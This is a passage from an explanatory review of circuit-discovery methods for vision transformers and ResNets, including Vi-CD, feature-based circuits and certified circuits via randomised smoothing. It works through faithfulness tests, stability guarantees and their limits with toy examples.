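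On the supervised transformer ViT-B, the circuits reached nearly perfect accuracy with fewer than 10 per cent of the connections, or about 200. The team compared Vi-CD with random pruning and with two faster methods from research on language models. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of every replacement from gradients and did little better than random pruning. EAP-IG averages the gradients over several steps, much as integrated gradients does. It came closest to Vi-CD, but its circuits had about ten times as many connections at similar accuracy. Vi-CD is slower because it must test each connection at least once.

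### What inpainting leaves in the picture

Inpainting removes the cat but not the food bowl. Suppose a model answers "cat" when the cat logit is at least 4, and two connections contribute to it:

| Connection | Original photograph | Inpainted copy |
|---|---|---|
| Ears | 3 | 0 |
| Bowl | 2 | 2 |
| Cat logit | 5 | 2 |

Replacing the bowl connection's value with the one from the inpainted copy changes nothing, so Vi-CD prunes the connection, leaving only the ears in the circuit. In the final test, the ears contribute 3 from the original and the bowl contributes 2 from the inpainted copy. The logit is 5, so the model answers "cat" and the circuit passes. Without the bowl's contribution, the logit would have been 3 and the answer wrong.

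Żukowska and colleagues consider this an advantage because it directs the search towards the object and away from background correlations. But the circuit shows only the ears, so an auditor could miss that the model may also need the bowl. The circuit may still reveal some reliance on the background, because attention mixes information about the cat into the patches around it. Repeating the search with pairs that keep the cat and change the background would be a more dependable check. Reporting the accuracy on the inpainted copies alone would also help, since it shows how often the background is enough for a correct answer.

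Vi-CD can find a shortcut when the image pairs isolate it. CLIP sometimes classifies a picture by a word written on it, so the team added words such as "orange" and "church" to photographs and looked for connections that carried the effect of the text. They estimated how the text shifted the output of each component in the circuit and subtracted that shift. With large text, the share of pictures that CLIP labelled with the written word fell from 39.1 to 2.8 per cent, while accuracy on pictures without text fell only from 57.0 to 55.8 per cent. With text around the border, accuracy on pictures without text fell further, from 57.1 to 49.9 per cent.

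Applying the same treatment to an equal number of connections outside the circuit did not stop the attacks until the model's general performance had dropped badly. The circuit therefore contains components that matter for reading text. The result is weaker evidence about the connections, because the treatment changes a component's output, which components outside the circuit may also receive.

### Circuits made of learned features

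An attention head can carry several kinds of information at once, so a circuit of heads and MLPs does not show which cues pass through it. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) builds circuits from the features of sparse autoencoders, one trained on the residual stream at each layer. In the last layer, it keeps the features with the largest estimated effect on the category's logit. Working back to the first layer, it then keeps the features in each layer that most affect those already chosen.

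This work measures faithfulness as a ratio:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{empty circuit})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{empty circuit})}$$

Here $m$ is the category's logit minus the average logit of all categories. If the full model scores 8, the empty circuit 2 and the circuit 7, faithfulness is (7 − 2)/(8 − 2), or about 0.83. The test sets features outside the circuit to their median values across many images. A bowl feature outside the circuit would lose whatever this particular bowl added, so this test can reveal reliance on the background that Vi-CD's test would miss.

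The table gives some of the results, in per cent, averaged over circuits of different sizes on 1,500 ImageNet photographs.

| | ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, chosen features | 94.1 | 85.1 | 82.3 |
| Faithfulness, chosen units | 61.4 | 42.8 | 32.4 |
| Faithfulness, random features | 30.2 | 27.5 | 27.0 |
| Score lost without the chosen features | 99.6 | 99.8 | 99.7 |
| Score lost without random features | 78.1 | 90.1 | 84.4 |

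The chosen features preserve the score far better than random ones. Removing them is a less informative test, because removing random features also destroys most of the score. Neither test measures whether the features affect one another as the circuit shows. To check this, the researchers removed the circuit's features in one layer and measured how far its features in later layers fell. They fell by 54 to 55 per cent on average, compared with 31 to 36 per cent in random circuits.

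To keep the circuits readable, the method averages each feature over all patches of an image, which discards the feature's position. Such a circuit could show that windows and wheels both support "car", but not that the windows have to be above the wheels.

Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026) also averaged over patches in *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*. They studied how CLIP and DINOv2 get from a simple icon to an abstract category such as "angry", and suspected that the models connect the two through concrete things such as flames or a face. They took their features from transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to predict an MLP's output from its input.

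The researchers trace credit backwards from the logit. If a flame feature contributes 3 to "angry" and a face feature contributes 1, the flame feature gets 0.75 of the credit and the face feature gets 0.25. If orange and jagged edges contribute equally to the flame feature, each gets 0.375. When they added strong noise to the CLIP features on the paths that carried half of the credit, the probability of the correct category fell about sevenfold. Disturbing the same number of features outside the circuit had almost no effect.

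However, the circuits were not enough by themselves to preserve the logit. With everything else disrupted, a circuit did no better than a random set of features of the same size. The team then restored the most active features outside it. With 3 per cent of them restored, the logit reached 50 per cent of its normal value, and with 4 per cent it reached 98 per cent. A random circuit with the same 4 per cent restored stayed below 25 per cent. These results fit Ding and colleagues' description of their circuits as a necessary backbone, but some of the steps to "angry" must run through features that the circuit leaves out.

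The features' names also need to be read with caution. A language model listed what each icon shows, and a feature can only be named after something in the icon being studied. A feature that responds to both red and circles is named "red" whenever there is no circle. This makes the circuit easier to read but hides the feature's other meaning. Human judges found a specific relation to the category in 74.6 per cent of the strong links and in 22.9 per cent of deliberately mismatched ones. Their answers measure how plausible the links are, and the noise experiments test whether the model uses them.

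### Voting on what belongs in a circuit

All these methods start from a set of example photographs, and swapping a few of them can change the circuit. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) address this with randomised smoothing, which runs a procedure on many randomly altered inputs and turns the level of agreement into a guarantee. They delete each photograph with probability $p_{\text{del}}$, run any discovery method on the rest, and repeat this 1,000 times. A component joins the circuit if the share of runs that include it is above a threshold $\tau$, and stays out if that share is below $1 - \tau$. Between these values the procedure abstains, which also leaves the component out.

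Suppose someone edits $r$ of the photographs by adding, deleting or swapping them. With probability $p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}$, a run deletes every photograph affected by the edits and works with the same images as it would have before. The edits can therefore lower a component's share of the votes by at most $1 - p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}$. A component that started above $\tau$ keeps its majority if $\tau - (1 - p_{\text{del}}^{\,r})$ is at least one-half. Solving for $r$ gives the number of edits that the guarantee covers:

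$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}} \right\rfloor$$

With $\tau = 0.9$ and $p_{\text{del}} = 0.9$, this is log 0.6 / log 0.9 = 4.85, which rounds down to 4 edits. The main vision experiments used $\tau = 0.95$ and $p_{\text{del}} = 0.6$, which covers one edit to a set of 50 photographs. Covering more edits requires deleting more photographs in each run, so the set must be larger. With 1,000 photographs per category, the method could cover 59 edits and still find accurate circuits.

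Anani and colleagues say the guarantee means that the certified circuit does not change, but their proof covers only the majority vote. Suppose a discovery method includes a unit unless one particular photograph is present. Without that photograph, the unit gets every vote. Adding the photograph reduces this to 60 per cent, because 60 per cent of the runs delete it. The unit still has a majority, as they proved, but it is below the 95 per cent threshold, so the procedure would drop it from the circuit.

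### More accurate than the model itself

In the vision experiments, the team looked for circuits of units in a ResNet-101 for 100 ImageNet categories. The uncertified method keeps the units in each layer that are most relevant to the category. To test a circuit, they set all the other units to zero and measured accuracy on images of that category. The table gives accuracy, with the share of units in the circuit in brackets.

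| Test images | Full model | Uncertified circuit | Certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% (70%) | 95% (34%) |
| ImageNet-A, photographs chosen to fool classifiers | 7% | 60% (40%) | 94% (34%) |
| OOD-CV, unusual settings and poses | 20% | 73% (40%) | 93% (27%) |
| ImageNet-C, blurred photographs | 57% | 72% (70%) | 92% (42%) |
| ImageNet-O, objects outside ImageNet's categories | 81% | 93% (70%) | 98% (42%) |

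Certified circuits are smaller and score higher in every row. A simple majority vote over the same 1,000 runs did clearly worse, so the strict threshold contributes to the gain. On ViT-B/16, certification improved the best accuracy by about two points at most. The scores are somewhat optimistic because each is for the circuit size that did best on those test images, and the team also used the same ImageNet photographs to find the circuits.

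A more serious problem is that each circuit is tested only on images of its own category. A circuit that output "crocodile" for every picture would score 100 per cent on crocodiles. Removing the units that support other categories could push a network in that direction, and the ImageNet-O result suggests that this happens. ImageNet-O pictures show objects that belong to none of ImageNet's categories, so a score of 98 per cent presumably means that the circuits output their own category when it was not in the picture. Testing the crocodile circuit on photographs of lizards and logs would show how often it wrongly outputs "crocodile".

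The full model classifies only 7 per cent of the ImageNet-A photographs correctly, so a circuit that explained the model's behaviour should also fail on most of them. A circuit that scores 94 per cent may be a better crocodile detector, but it does not reproduce the model's behaviour. Vi-CD's definition of faithfulness would not detect this, because it only limits how much worse the circuit may be than the model. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* treats a ratio above 1 as undesirable but counts it as 1, so a circuit that overshoots still receives the full score. A stricter measure would count how often the circuit and the model give the same answer, including the same wrong answer.

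### Stable and true

The guarantee covers only the circuit's stability, so a certified circuit may still describe the model incorrectly. For example, if a discovery method ignored the photographs and always returned the same hundred units, every vote would be unanimous and all hundred units would be certified.

Anani and colleagues argue that abstaining removes spurious cues. In the circuit for digital watches, the certified units responded to watch faces and dials, while many of the units the procedure abstained on responded to hands and wrists. But votes on a wrist unit may split because only some of the photographs show wrists. If the model does use wrists as evidence of a watch, the certified circuit leaves out a premise that an auditor would want to find. A background that appears in nearly every photograph, such as water behind ducks, would tend to get consistent votes and stay in the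 circuit.

Anani and colleagues contrast their work with *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026), which uses neural network verification to prove that a fixed circuit stays faithful under small changes to the input image. For a cat circuit, this proof would cover slight changes in pixel brightness, whereas a certificate from randomised smoothing covers swapping one of the cat photographs used to find the circuit. Neither guarantee covers removing the food bowl from an image. Like the proofs for sets of pixels, the verification is limited to small models, while the voting procedure works on ordinary ImageNet classifiers.

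### When several circuits pass

More than one circuit can pass the same test. Żukowska and colleagues ran Vi-CD 20 times per category, each time with a different sample of 128 photographs. They measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of connections in both by the number in at least one. The overlap was between 0.6 and 0.8. If two circuits have 200 connections each and an overlap of 0.7, they share about 165 and each has about 35 of its own. Across categories, 34.5 per cent of the connections appeared in at least 90 per cent of the runs.

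They attribute the variation to redundancy in the model, meaning that partly different circuits can do the same job. The toy model that accepts either ears with whiskers or a food bowl has this redundancy, so a search that prunes one connection at a time may keep either route. But the circuits agreed more as the number of photographs rose from 8 to 128. This suggests that some of the variation comes from small samples, since more photographs would not remove redundancy. To separate the two causes, a researcher could cut the connections found in only one circuit and check whether the other still works, then also cut the connections found only in the other and check whether the model fails.

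Certification does not determine which circuit is right. Anani and colleagues used three rules to score units in the same ResNet-101. The best certified circuits on ImageNet contained 34, 50 and 59 per cent of the units and had accuracies of 95, 82 and 82 per cent, respectively. All three carried the same guarantee against one edit, although their sizes show that they are different circuits.

For the cat classifier, one circuit might connect the bowl feature directly to the cat logit, while another connects it through a kitchen feature. Either circuit could still give the right answer with the rest of the network switched off. An auditor can compare them by cutting only the connection from bowl to kitchen in the full model. If the cat logit falls as far as it does when the bowl is missing from the photograph, the bowl's effect runs through the kitchen feature. If the logit stays the same,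 the bowl feature has another route to it, or a backup route has compensated for the cut. Cutting the direct connection as well would show whether the bowl's effect depends on at least one of the two connections.
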